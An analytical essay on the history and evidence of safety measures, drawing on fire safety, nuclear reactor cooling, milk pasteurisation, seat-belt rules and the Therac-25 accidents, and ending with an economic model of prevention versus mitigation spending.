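Crawford lists 27 great city fires, from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923. For most of that time people lived close together in wooden houses, lit and heated them with open flames, and fought fires with buckets. According to American Heritage's *The Tools* (2025), many cities required every house and business to keep at least one bucket, and everybody to run to the fire when someone raised the alarm.

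The fire hose, which appeared in the late 1600s, let firefighters bring water from a distance and aim it at the base of the flames, where it is most effective. Steam pumps, and later diesel ones, sent far more water to higher floors. Ponds and cisterns were not always close enough to supply these pumps, so cities installed hydrants. But water systems built for everyday household use often could not feed the hydrants during a large fire. Boston's chief engineer, John Damrell, had warned of this before the fire of 1872, which destroyed 776 buildings. CertaSite, an American fire-protection company, reports that the city ignored him and that firefighters struggled to find hydrants with enough pressure.

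The equipment also needed competent crews. Many early firefighters were untrained volunteers, and Crawford mentions two rival teams that got into a fist fight after arriving at the same fire. In the nineteenth century, cities replaced the volunteers with professional brigades organised almost like military units.

Crews have to hear about a fire early, because fires grow faster as they get bigger. If a fire doubled in size every minute, a crew that arrived five minutes sooner would face one 32 times smaller. Watchmen used to raise the alarm by shouting or ringing bells. The telegraph and telephone carried it faster, and with automatic detectors nobody had to notice the fire first. Sprinklers both detect a fire and start fighting it.

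Other changes made fires less likely to start. Electric lights and heaters replaced many open flames, although early wiring and appliances were so shoddy that electricity at first increased the risk. Fire insurance companies then founded Underwriters Laboratories to set standards and test electrical products, and its label became a valued mark of quality. Crawford still thinks it is fragile to rely on preventing every spark, and compares it to lining up dominoes and trying to make sure nobody ever tips the first one. He considers it more robust to remove the fuel, as cities did by building in brick, stone and concrete.

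By the early 1900s, most fires in richer countries stayed within one building, but people inside it could still die. In 1903, scenery caught fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theater and 602 people died. Security Today's *From Curfew to Modern US Fire Safety* (2013) notes that the stage's fire curtain did not work properly and that the theatre had no sprinklers or emergency lighting. Because of such disasters, building codes came to require enough exits for everyone, doors that open outwards and stay unlocked, and furnishings that resist fire. People could also trust too much in solid construction. A reader's comment on The Roots of Progress recalls that the owners of the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta advertised it as "absolutely fireproof". The deadliest hotel fire in American history happened there in 1946.

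With ignition as the loss event, the measures in Crawford's history fill all four cells of the table of technical and social measures:

| | Prevention: fewer fires start | Mitigation: a fire does less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Electric light and heat in place of open flames; safer wiring | Pumps, hoses and hydrants; automatic alarms; sprinklers; brick walls; doors that open outwards |
| Social | Curfews; testing and certification of electrical products | Professional brigades; an emergency telephone number; building codes; rules that keep exits unlocked |

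Many of the technical measures worked only because of a social one. Hydrants needed a city willing to pay for bigger pipes, and electric heating needed someone to test the heaters. Brick walls spread because of codes. Those codes need tests to show whether a material resists fire and inspectors to check that builders use it. The tests may be poor guides to real fires, as the filter-paper test for cigarettes was. Spinardi (2016), writing from the sociology of science, asks how rigorous the knowledge behind fire regulation is and how people apply it.

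Wildfires in Los Angeles in 2025 killed 31 people and caused an estimated $250 billion in damage, according to Convective's *How to stop wildfire*, an investor's newsletter. It blames unmaintained vegetation, old electrical equipment and homes unsuited to fire country, and criticises the search for a single culprit. The disaster weakens Crawford's claim that great city fires are "largely a thing of the past", but its multiple causes fit his argument that several things have to go right at once.

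### Fire deaths over a century

In *Fire Safety — a Remarkable Success Story* (2020), the fire scientist Vyto Babrauskas fitted a curve to American fire deaths. The curve falls from 9.13 deaths per 100,000 people in 1913 to 1.04 in 2010, then stays level until 2018, when his data end.

Babrauskas thinks that statistics cannot show why the death rate fell, so he offers a list of causes based on professional experience. It includes better building codes, fire departments and medical care, smoke detectors and sprinklers, but also a better-educated public and central heating, which replaced dangerous stoves and kerosene heaters. People did not install central heating or stay in school longer mainly to avoid fires, and neither change appears in Crawford's history. Other changes made fires worse. Plastic furniture, which can burn faster, became common from about 1970, yet the death rate kept falling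 for another forty years.

Prevention and mitigation are hard to separate in more recent figures. HFSC (2026), a coalition that promotes home sprinklers, cites National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) figures for American one- and two-family homes. Since 1980 the number of fires has fallen by 56%, while the death rate per fire has risen by 44%. Together these changes imply about 37% fewer deaths (0.44 × 1.44 ≈ 0.63). On these numbers, the whole improvement came from having fewer fires. NFPA attributes the higher death rate per fire to flammable contents and open floor plans, according to The Big Red Guide, a fire-industry news site.

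However, the statistics cover only fires that people report. If a smoke alarm wakes a family in time to put out a burning wastebasket, they may never call the fire department. Alarms could therefore reduce the number of reported fires and raise the share that are serious. Part of the apparent success in prevention would then be due to mitigation.

Deaths per fire did fall in apartment buildings, which The Big Red Guide describes as more heavily regulated than one- and two-family homes. Regulation may be the reason, but apartment buildings also differ from houses in how they are built and who lives in them.

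### Alarms and sprinklers

Sprinklers seem to make home fires much less deadly. *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*, a Pennsylvania state guide, cites NFPA figures for 2017–2021 showing that the death rate per fire was 89% lower in homes with sprinklers. The sprinklers operated in 95% of the fires large enough to activate them. Injuries were only 31% less frequent. NFPA Journal (2024) explains that many of them happened in fires too small to set off the sprinklers, or while someone was trying to fight the fire before the sprinklers came on.

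For smoke alarms, Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reports that a working alarm reduces the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%. An older report, NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, compares different combinations of equipment with having no alarm or automatic extinguishing system:

| Equipment in the home | Deaths per 1,000 reported fires |
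|---|---|
| Battery-powered smoke alarms | 23% lower |
| Hardwired smoke alarms | 63% lower |
| Hardwired smoke alarms and sprinklers | 90% lower |

By these figures, a number of fires that would kill 100 people in homes with no protection would kill 37 in homes with hardwired alarms and 10 in homes that also had sprinklers. Among homes with hardwired alarms, the death rate per fire is therefore 73% lower in those that also have sprinklers.

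These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the equipment. Battery-powered and hardwired alarms make much the same noise, so something else must explain the large gap between them. Dead or missing batteries probably account for some of it. Differences between the homes may account for more, since hardwired alarms and sprinklers are most common in newer buildings, which also differ in layout and occupants.

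People who died despite a working alarm were more likely than other victims to have a disability or to have been close to where the fire began, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. An alarm can do little for someone who cannot leave. Ahrens (2022) points out in *US Experience with Sprinklers* that sprinklers may also come too late for a person whose clothing has caught fire.

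NFPA's choice of which fires to count also affects its figures. According to VdS, a German fire-safety organisation, NFPA's count of sprinklered buildings excludes those with only partial protection and fires that began in areas without sprinklers. The results therefore describe complete systems, and a cheaper partial system might do worse. However, NFPA Journal notes that the death rates are based on whether sprinklers were present, even if they failed to operate, which makes working sprinklers look slightly less effective than they are.

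None of these problems seems large enough to explain away an 89% difference. Newer wiring, for example, should reduce the number of fires more than the number of deaths per fire. But the exact percentage is not a reliable forecast of what would happen if every old house had sprinklers.

### Whether all the measures were needed

Crawford shows that cities adopted many measures and became safer, but not that they needed every measure, since one alone may have produced the improvement.

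His case is strongest for firefighting, because a pump needs water and even a well-equipped crew can do little if it arrives an hour late. It is weaker for prevention and firefighting taken together, because success with one leaves less for the other to do. Some measures also replaced others, as when telephones took over from watchmen and electric light made the curfew largely unnecessary. All of these measures belong in a history of fire safety, but no city needed them all at once.

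A history of success can also make useless measures look useful. For example, a historian could easily credit fire-safe cigarette laws with part of the fall in home-fire deaths, but the comparison of states that adopted the laws at different times found no clear effect.

Researchers can separate the effect of one measure from the rest if it reached some people earlier than others, or if it protects some people and not others. The study of child-resistant lighters used the second approach by comparing fires started by younger and older children. Researchers could use the first approach for sprinklers by comparing similar towns that began to require them in different years. A fire department with too few free smoke alarms for everyone could choose at random which households receive them, then follow up both those households and the ones that went without. The nineteenth-century changes are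 harder to study because many cities improved their water supplies, brigades and buildings during the same few decades.

Without such comparisons, experts can reach quite different conclusions from the same decline. NFPA, which writes fire codes, gives most credit to government, up-to-date codes and an informed public. Its *The Act that Transformed Fire Safety* (2025) highlights a 1974 law that paid for research, training and education. NFPA says the United States went from having the most fire casualties of any industrialised nation to being arguably the safest country. The law may well have helped, but the death rate on Babrauskas's curve had already been falling for sixty years.

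Sprinklers are the best candidate for a measure that could provide most of the protection alone, but they need a water supply, and many buildings get them only when a law requires it. In Fire Safety Matters' *Silver bullet of fire safety*, a speaker from New York's fire department calls them "the closest thing to a silver bullet". He was describing a city law that requires sprinklers in buildings over 100 feet tall, with a summons for owners who do not comply. Only 5% of American homes have sprinklers, according to The Big Red Guide.

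The evidence therefore supports Crawford's claim that no single measure made cities safe. It gives less support to his advice to "embrace every idea that can provide any increment of security" in artificial intelligence, because some measures achieve nothing and others cost more than they are worth.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The experience of American hospitals suggests that adding more measures is not enough to make a system safe. Hospitals have introduced checklists, new technology and campaigns against blaming staff since 1999, when an Institute of Medicine report drew attention to medical errors. Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that progress has been limited, because reformers have worked on separate parts of healthcare without changing how the parts fit together.

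Engineers traditionally study each part of a system separately and, after an accident, trace a chain of failures back to a root cause. Leveson thinks this misses accidents that happen when every part works as intended. A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert. She therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact with one another and their surroundings. An investigator has to examine the whole arrangement of laws, regulators, managers, workers and machines that was supposed to control the hazard.

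One of Leveson's examples is a hospital patient who did not receive a necessary drug before surgery. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no patient had come to harm. This operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her that it required the drug. The doctor was confused too. Their usual handover did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not show who should give it, and no procedure required anyone to check. A conventional investigation might have blamed the nurse, but punishing or retraining her would have left the next nurse with the same problem. The same thing had happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's methods.

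A sensible change in one place can also cause trouble elsewhere. To encourage safety, some organisations rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents. People began to hide minor incidents, so nobody corrected their causes, and serious accidents increased. Hospitals have added staffing rules, checklists and pauses before surgery to make complex outpatient operations safer, but doctors and nurses often skip these checks because they slow down a service that hospitals chose partly for its speed and low cost.

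Locked cockpit doors are a more extreme case. They keep attackers away from the pilots, but a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep his captain out before flying the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson still favours the locks because she considers an attack from the cabin much more likely. She does not expect system design to remove every trade-off.

Her approach also leaves plenty of room for technical measures. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, which can send liquid food where a drug should go. Rules and training can make this mistake less common, but tubes with incompatible connectors make it impossible. Leveson, too, would rather eliminate a hazard than control it, but she adds that the safest design usually combines prevention with a way to reverse a mistake before it does harm.

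She extends this reasoning to resilience. Skilled people can handle an unexpected event only if they find out about it in time and have some means of responding. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were highly trained, but they lost the instruments that showed what was happening and the electrical power they needed to respond.

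### How strong the systems argument is

Leveson's main evidence is commercial aviation, where accidents are extremely rare despite tens of millions of flights a year. She attributes this to aircraft design, training, incident reporting and regulation that reinforce one another, and she believes many of the most effective improvements were social and organisational. The example shows that a very complex system can be very safe, but not how much of the improvement came from designing the system as a whole, because aviation also gained better engines, instruments and weather forecasts. She gives no accident rates from before and after a particular reform, so her account of aviation is open to the same doubt as Crawford's history of fire.

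For healthcare, Leveson cites a 2014 report from the US Department of Health and Human Services, which she says found that the significant improvements since 1999 came from changes to the overall system, such as new payment incentives and better sharing of information, rather than from narrowly targeted fixes. This is more useful evidence because it compares kinds of reform within one field. But a hospital could change its payment incentives without using Leveson's methods. She calls early attempts to apply those methods in healthcare "very promising", but many of the works she lists are student theses or workshop presentations, and she gives no figures for how many patients the methods protected from harm.

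Erik Hollnagel, a safety theorist, proposes a rival approach called Safety-II, in which investigators study how work normally succeeds and treat people's ability to adapt as a resource. Leveson objects that "going right" is too vague to guide an engineer, because a chemical plant can meet its production quota while polluting the neighbourhood. She also warns that people who repeatedly skip a precaution without harm may conclude that skipping it is safe. These are good reasons not to learn only from success. But her own account of the missing drug depends on knowing how the nurse and doctor normally worked, the kind of knowledge Hollnagel wants investigators to collect.

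The systems view may also explain too much. Almost any accident involves some weakness in communication, management or regulation, and an investigator who looks widely enough will probably find one. If a reform fails, its supporters can say it did not cover enough of the system. A fair test would specify the changes in advance and compare harm at hospitals that made them with harm at similar hospitals that did not.

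Narrow fixes can also work. Child-resistant lighters reduced fires without changing family life more widely, and random inspections reduced injuries in California without redesigning whole industries. Leveson says that workplace safety has made little progress because it concentrates on workers' behaviour. That may describe many employers, but workplace safety specialists have ranked changes to equipment above changes to behaviour for decades. Leveson intends systems theory to supplement the study of separate parts. It is most useful where many people and machines affect one another, as in a hospital, and less useful where one mechanism controls most of the danger, as in a lighter.

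## Four cases in which one kind of measure replaced another

Cities kept most of the fire precautions they adopted, so their history doesn't show how they would have done with fewer. A measure is easier to judge when people give it up or stop relying on it, because any harm it was preventing should then appear. Regulators, health officials and manufacturers have done this with nuclear reactors, milk, seat belts and a radiotherapy machine.

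### Emergency cooling in place of reactor containment

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the fuel in its core is still radioactive. This decay heat starts at about 7% of the reactor's earlier output, enough to melt the core if nothing cools it. American reactors had several safeguards against this, the last of which was the containment building, a steel and concrete shell up to twenty storeys high.

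Until the mid-1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected containment to limit the damage even if the core melted. The worst accident its experts had imagined involved someone leaving a door in the containment building open, according to *Containing the Atom*, a history from the NRC, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

Utilities then began ordering much larger reactors. These produced more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In the summer of 1966, the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety asked what would happen if the core melted at two proposed plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. Molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel around the core and then through the concrete floor, a scenario people called the "China syndrome". The fuel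 might also react with water and cause a steam explosion.

Neither manufacturer had a sure way to deal with a molten core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" at Indian Point but did not regard it as a proven safeguard. Both companies relied mainly on emergency core cooling, which sprays or floods the core with water after a leak. If core melting is the loss event, emergency cooling is prevention and containment is mitigation.

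The advisory committee wanted the AEC to improve emergency cooling and to look for designs that could withstand a molten core without it. The commissioners feared that a public letter on the subject would cause alarm, so they persuaded the committee to withhold it while a task force investigated. The task force, led by the reactor expert William Ergen, acknowledged in its October 1967 report that containment might fail if emergency cooling did. But it considered the existing cooling systems good enough to rely on, and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown.

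The AEC also redirected its research. It had been planning to melt the core of LOFT, a small test reactor in Idaho. In 1967 it decided to use LOFT to test emergency cooling instead, and the redesign virtually halted construction for two years. Regulators therefore had to wait longer for evidence about the safeguard they now relied on most, and they lost an experiment that would have shown how a melted core behaves.

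An executive at General Electric suggested that better prevention might let manufacturers cut back on equipment for limiting the consequences of an accident. Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, disagreed and told the commissioners that plants needed both kinds of safeguard until the probability of a major accident was negligible. The AEC had come to rely mainly on prevention, but it still required containment.

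Adding equipment to limit the damage from an accident could also cause one. In October 1966, fuel partly melted at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan, which had an experimental type of reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had installed pieces of zirconium to disperse the fuel if it melted, but two of them broke loose and blocked the coolant.

Emergency cooling soon looked less dependable as well. In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The model had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. The experiment showed that engineers could not reliably predict how emergency cooling would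 perform, though it did not prove that the cooling would fail.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet. In June 1971 it issued interim standards that in effect limited how much heat reactors could generate. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the standards inadequate, and some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists had doubts. Public hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days. According to the NRC's shorter history of nuclear regulation, the transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages, and the final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards.

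At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but this accident began with minor equipment failures. Afterwards the NRC paid more attention to small failures, operator training and emergency planning.

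The accident showed that Beck was right to keep both safeguards, but it did not prove the advisory committee wrong about containment. Staff flooded the core again before the fuel melted through the vessel, so the containment building never had to withstand the accident the committee had worried about. At Fukushima in 2011, cooling was lost for longer, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped.

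### Pasteurisation in place of clean farms

At the start of the twentieth century, milk usually reached American city households unrefrigerated and two or three days old. It could carry typhoid, scarlet fever and tuberculosis. Some reformers wanted farms to produce milk clean enough to drink raw, while others wanted to heat the milk to kill any germs.

Henry Coit, a doctor in Newark, New Jersey, organised the first scheme for certified milk in 1893. A commission of doctors set strict standards for the cows, barns and workers, and approved milk from farms that met them. Pasteurisation treated the milk after it left the farm. The recommended method in 1916 was to heat the milk to 145°F (63°C) for 30 minutes and cool it quickly, according to *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026).

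Certification tried to keep bacteria out of the milk, which the hierarchy of controls would seem to favour, but it depended on many people being careful every day. New York's milk came from 44,000 farms, and an estimated 127,000 people handled it daily. Any of them could carry typhoid without symptoms, and a farm inspector could do nothing about contamination on the way to the city. A pasteurising plant could treat milk from many farms in one place, after much of the handling was over.

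Certified milk was also expensive. In large cities in 1936, it cost an average of 17.4 cents, compared with 13.3 cents for high-grade pasteurised milk. Pasteurisation added less than half a cent a gallon in 1922.

Opponents complained that heating milk spoiled the taste and destroyed nutrients. They were right about vitamin C, and health officials advised people to eat oranges. Some officials also worried that farmers would become careless if they knew a plant would heat their milk to kill germs, and observers at the time saw signs of this.

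Chicago tried to clean up its milk supply before it made pasteurisation compulsory. A 1908 law required farmers to test their cows for tuberculosis, and allowed milk from infected herds only if it was pasteurised. Compulsory testing might have led to the slaughter of up to a quarter of Illinois's cattle, and the state then banned it. In 1912 the city passed a new ordinance. From 1914, milk that did not qualify for the higher, "inspected" grade had to be pasteurised, and by 1916 nearly all of Chicago's milk was.

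By 1936, 135 American cities had pasteurised their entire milk supply, though only 65 required it by law. Small towns were slower to change. Pasteurised milk made up only 24.5% of the supply in places with one or two thousand people, compared with more than 97% in cities of over half a million. By then, most outbreaks of disease from milk were occurring in towns of under 10,000.

Feigenbaum and colleagues used the timing of local laws to separate the effect of pasteurisation from other changes. They compared cities before and after their ordinances took effect, from 1905 to 1936, with cities that had no ordinance or had pasteurised less of their milk. They estimated that the ordinances cut typhoid deaths by 34% and combined deaths from three milk-borne diseases, including typhoid, by 16%. By their figures, this prevented 800 to 1,200 deaths a year.

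The estimates are hard to reconcile. Deaths from the other two diseases, scarlet fever and non-pulmonary tuberculosis, fell by about 25%, so the total for all three apparently fell by less than either part. Estimates from separate statistical models need not add up exactly, but this gap is large.

The typhoid estimate also looks high, because the ordinances raised the pasteurised share of a city's milk by only 15 to 18 percentage points. If the share rose from 60% to 77%, raw milk would fall from 40% of the supply to 23%, a drop of a little over two-fifths. For typhoid deaths to fall by 34%, raw milk would have to have caused about four-fifths of them, although dirty water was another major source. The ordinances may have had a larger effect than the rise in share alone would, because they often specified pasteurisation temperatures and times, which would have made milk from existing plants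 safer.

The study found no clear effect on infant deaths. Many families were already boiling their babies' milk or buying it pasteurised, and charities and cities ran depots that supplied safe milk to poorer households. A law passed later would have added little protection for those infants.

Inspection also had some success. *Safeguarding Consumers Through Minimum Quality Standards* (Anderson, Charles and colleagues, 2022) found that city milk inspections between 1880 and 1910 reduced deaths from water-borne and food-borne diseases by 12 to 19%. An earlier paper by the same team, *Estimating the Effects of Milk Inspections on Infant and Child Mortality*, found only small, statistically insignificant effects on deaths among infants and children under five. The inspectors mostly looked for milk that sellers had skimmed or watered down, a much looser check than certifying a farm.

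Sarah Komisarow's *Public Health Regulation and Mortality* (2017) examines early twentieth-century milk laws. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues' summary, the laws reduced deaths from diarrhoea and enteritis among one-year-olds but had limited effects on other deaths. None of these studies directly compares people who drank certified milk with people who drank pasteurised milk, and they cover different years and diseases, so their percentages do not show which method was more effective.

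The case for pasteurisation as a replacement rests more on how it works. Heat kills the bacteria whether they came from a cow, a milker or a dirty can, so the method works even if the farm is not clean, provided the plant heats the milk properly and keeps it clean afterwards. Cities therefore regulated the plants, and many also kept their farm inspections and tuberculosis tests.

### Belt laws in place of automatic protection

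American regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them. The regulators then turned to restraints that work without any action by the occupant, such as air bags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. As a temporary alternative, manufacturers could install an ignition interlock, and they did so in most 1974 models. The interlock prevented the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

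The interlock got many drivers to wear belts. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed in 1975 that about 59% of drivers in cars with interlocks wore a belt, compared with 28% in slightly older cars that had only a buzzer and a light. But the interlock annoyed people intensely, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Voters would not put up with the device, which was of the kind Weinberg had recommended, and in October 1974 Congress prohibited regulators from requiring interlocks and banned buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds.

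Regulators issued a new requirement for automatic restraints in 1977, but the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981, before it took effect. Manufacturers had planned to meet it almost entirely with detachable automatic belts, and the government argued that many people would detach them and leave them that way.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the government had not justified the cancellation. All nine justices agreed that the government should have considered requiring air bags if detachable belts were the problem. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. A person has to fasten an ordinary belt, but an automatic belt stays in use until someone detaches it.

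Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, responded in July 1984 with a rule that treated seat belt laws and automatic restraints as alternatives. Car manufacturers would have to phase in automatic restraints from the 1987 model year. But the government would drop the requirement if, by April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the population had passed belt laws that met certain conditions, such as a fine of at least $25. The manufacturers wanted to avoid the requirement, so they paid for a campaign to persuade states to pass belt laws.

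Nearly every car on the road already had belts, so a law requiring people to wear them could protect people in old cars immediately, while air bags would spread only as people replaced their cars. In NHTSA's surveys of 19 cities, belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, as the first laws took effect. Publicity campaigns probably contributed, but such a rapid rise after years of little change suggests that the laws mattered.

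Most states had passed a belt law by the deadline, but many of the laws did not meet Dole's conditions for replacing the automatic restraint requirement, so the requirement stayed and the country had both measures. In 1991 Congress went further and required frontal air bags in all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade.

National belt use reached 71% in 2000, 85% in 2010 and about 91% in 2024. New Hampshire is still the only state without a belt law for adults.

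Neither measure could have fully replaced the other. NHTSA estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%, whereas a frontal air bag reduces it by about 14% for someone without a belt. An air bag helps little when a car rolls over or throws someone out. Belt laws do not get everyone to wear a belt, and an air bag may be the only protection for those who don't. These people are now fewer than one in ten of those observed on the road but about half of the vehicle occupants killed.

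The attempt to replace belts with air bags also contributed to the children's deaths described earlier, because American air bags had to inflate with great force to protect an adult who was not wearing a belt.

### Software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

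The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

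AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the company left out some of that hardware and relied on software to check the machine. The software included routines from older models, which seemed to have a good safety record.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake within a few seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time part of the program failed to register the change. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays.

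The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to frequent, unexplained error messages, so she pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. Leveson and Turner cite estimates that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180, in less than a second and in a small area of his body. He died five months later. The month after his overdose, the same fault gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

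After the Texas accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software fault in his Therac-20. Students using that machine entered treatments in unusual ways and often blew its fuses. The protective circuits had been stopping the dangerous beam, so the fault had led to repairs but no injuries. The Therac-20's good record was partly due to hardware that AECL had left out of the Therac-25.

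The company's safety analysis had not looked for such faults. It largely excluded software errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without explaining where the figure came from. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the problem. It changed how the machine checked the turntable and, less than a year before the Texas accidents, claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

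Correcting the fault in Texas was not enough, because a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter returned to zero every 256th time the program added to it, and the program skipped its check of the turntable when the counter was zero. AECL's eventual repairs included new hardware, such as a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

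Software was not bound to be worse than hardware, since a hardware interlock can jam and a program can run checks that would be difficult to build from switches. But in the Therac-25, the computer that controlled the beam was also responsible for catching its own errors. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a related concern in the nuclear industry, where engineers calculate very low accident probabilities by assuming that barriers fail independently because they work on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption, and this concern slowed the industry's adoption of computers.

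### When a replacement is likely to work

A new measure can safely replace an old one if it protects against the same failures and works without the old one. The four cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Old measure | New measure | Failures the new measure missed | Reliance on the old measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor containment | Emergency core cooling | Operators turning the cooling down; a core that melts anyway | Still needed as a backup |
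| Certified farms | Pasteurisation | Poor heating; contamination afterwards | Low, because heat works on dirty milk |
| Automatic restraints | Belt laws | People who ignore the law | None, because cars already had belts |
| Hardware interlocks | Software checks | Errors in the software itself | High, because the interlocks had hidden a fault |

Pasteurisation comes closest to a successful replacement. Belt laws also worked without automatic restraints, but they left enough people unprotected that air bags were still worth having. Emergency cooling was a reasonable response to doubts about containment, and the AEC avoided the worst consequences of those doubts by keeping the containment building. AECL removed a safeguard before showing that the new one could work alone.

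Four cases cannot establish a general rule, and the conditions are easier to apply after an accident. In the early 1980s, AECL could have argued that its software covered every failure the old interlocks had covered, and that years of use had shown it to be reliable. To test that claim, the company would have needed to know how often the Therac-20's interlocks had tripped. Hospitals could have reported each blown fuse, and engineers could have traced the cause while the hardware was still protecting patients.

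## What money buys before and after the event

Keeping an old safeguard while testing a new one means paying for both. Anyone with a limited budget must decide when a second safeguard is worth its price and how to divide the money between preventing a loss and limiting it. Economists have a simple model of this choice, and researchers in medicine and disaster planning have estimated what each kind of spending achieves.

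### The model of Ehrlich and Becker

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two things people can buy besides insurance. "Self-protection" lowers the probability of a loss, and "self-insurance" lowers its size. These correspond to prevention and mitigation. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) surveys the large literature that followed.

Ehrlich and Becker's full model allows for the fact that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. A simpler version counts only the dollars. Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on prevention and y dollars a year on mitigation. The yearly chance of a loss is p(x), and the size of the loss is L(y). The company wants to minimise its average yearly loss plus what it spends on safety:

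total cost = p(x)L(y) + x + y

One more dollar of prevention lowers the chance of a loss slightly. If p′(x) is the change in that chance per extra dollar, which is a negative number, the dollar saves −p′(x)L(y) on average. The company should keep spending on prevention as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar. The same reasoning applies to mitigation, so at the best mix:

−p′(x)L(y) = 1

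−p(x)L′(y) = 1

Together these conditions mean that p′(x)/p(x) = L′(y)/L(y), so the last dollar spent on prevention cuts the chance of a loss by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on mitigation cuts its size.

As in the earlier house-fire example, each kind of spending makes the other less valuable. In the two conditions, prevention saves less as mitigation lowers L(y), and mitigation saves less as prevention lowers p(x).

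For example, a company with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss loses $1 million a year on average. Halving either the chance or the size of the loss saves $500,000 a year. Once the company has halved one, halving the other saves only another $250,000. If each measure costs $300,000 a year, the company should buy only one, even though either would be worth buying alone. If each costs $200,000, it should buy both.

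### What the simple version leaves out

Whether a mix of prevention and mitigation is better than spending everything on one depends on how quickly returns diminish, which the halving example doesn't specify. Suppose $100,000 a year on prevention halves the chance of the loss, a second $100,000 only brings it down to a third of its original level, and mitigation reduces the size of the loss in the same way. Spending $200,000 on prevention alone would then cut the company's average loss from $1 million to $333,000, while splitting the money equally would cut it to $250,000.

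Splitting the money is not always better. If the second $100,000 halved the chance again, spending all $200,000 on prevention would leave the same average loss as splitting it, $250,000. If prevention were then even slightly cheaper than mitigation, the company should buy only prevention.

Returns can diminish very quickly. I.M. Matters (2010), a magazine for American physicians, reports calculations by the economist Louise Russell on screening for cervical cancer. A test every three years costs $41,000 per healthy year gained, compared with no screening. Moving from a test every three years to one every two years costs $1.3 million per additional healthy year, and moving from every two years to every year costs $3.3 million. The same test could therefore be called a bargain or a waste of money, depending on which schedules are compared.

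Uncertainty about p does not by itself favour prevention or mitigation. If the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, and halving either the chance or the size of the loss still saves $500,000 a year on average. But the chance is often uncertain because people don't know all the causes. If unknown causes account for half the risk, a barrier against the known ones can remove at most half of it, while a measure that limits the damage may work whatever the cause. Prevention is the safer purchase when engineers understand the cause but have never tested the emergency equipment.

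The formula also treats both kinds of measure as a yearly cost to the company. That is right for sprinklers, but people pay for medical treatment, rescue and repairs only when something has gone wrong. This can make waiting cheaper when a loss is rare. Suppose a $100 test could prevent an illness that costs $20,000 to treat. Testing 10,000 people costs $1 million. If 100 of them would have become ill, the test could save up to $2 million in treatment, but if only 20 would have, it could save at most $400,000, which is less than the testing costs. Testing might still be worthwhile for the sake of those 20 people's health.

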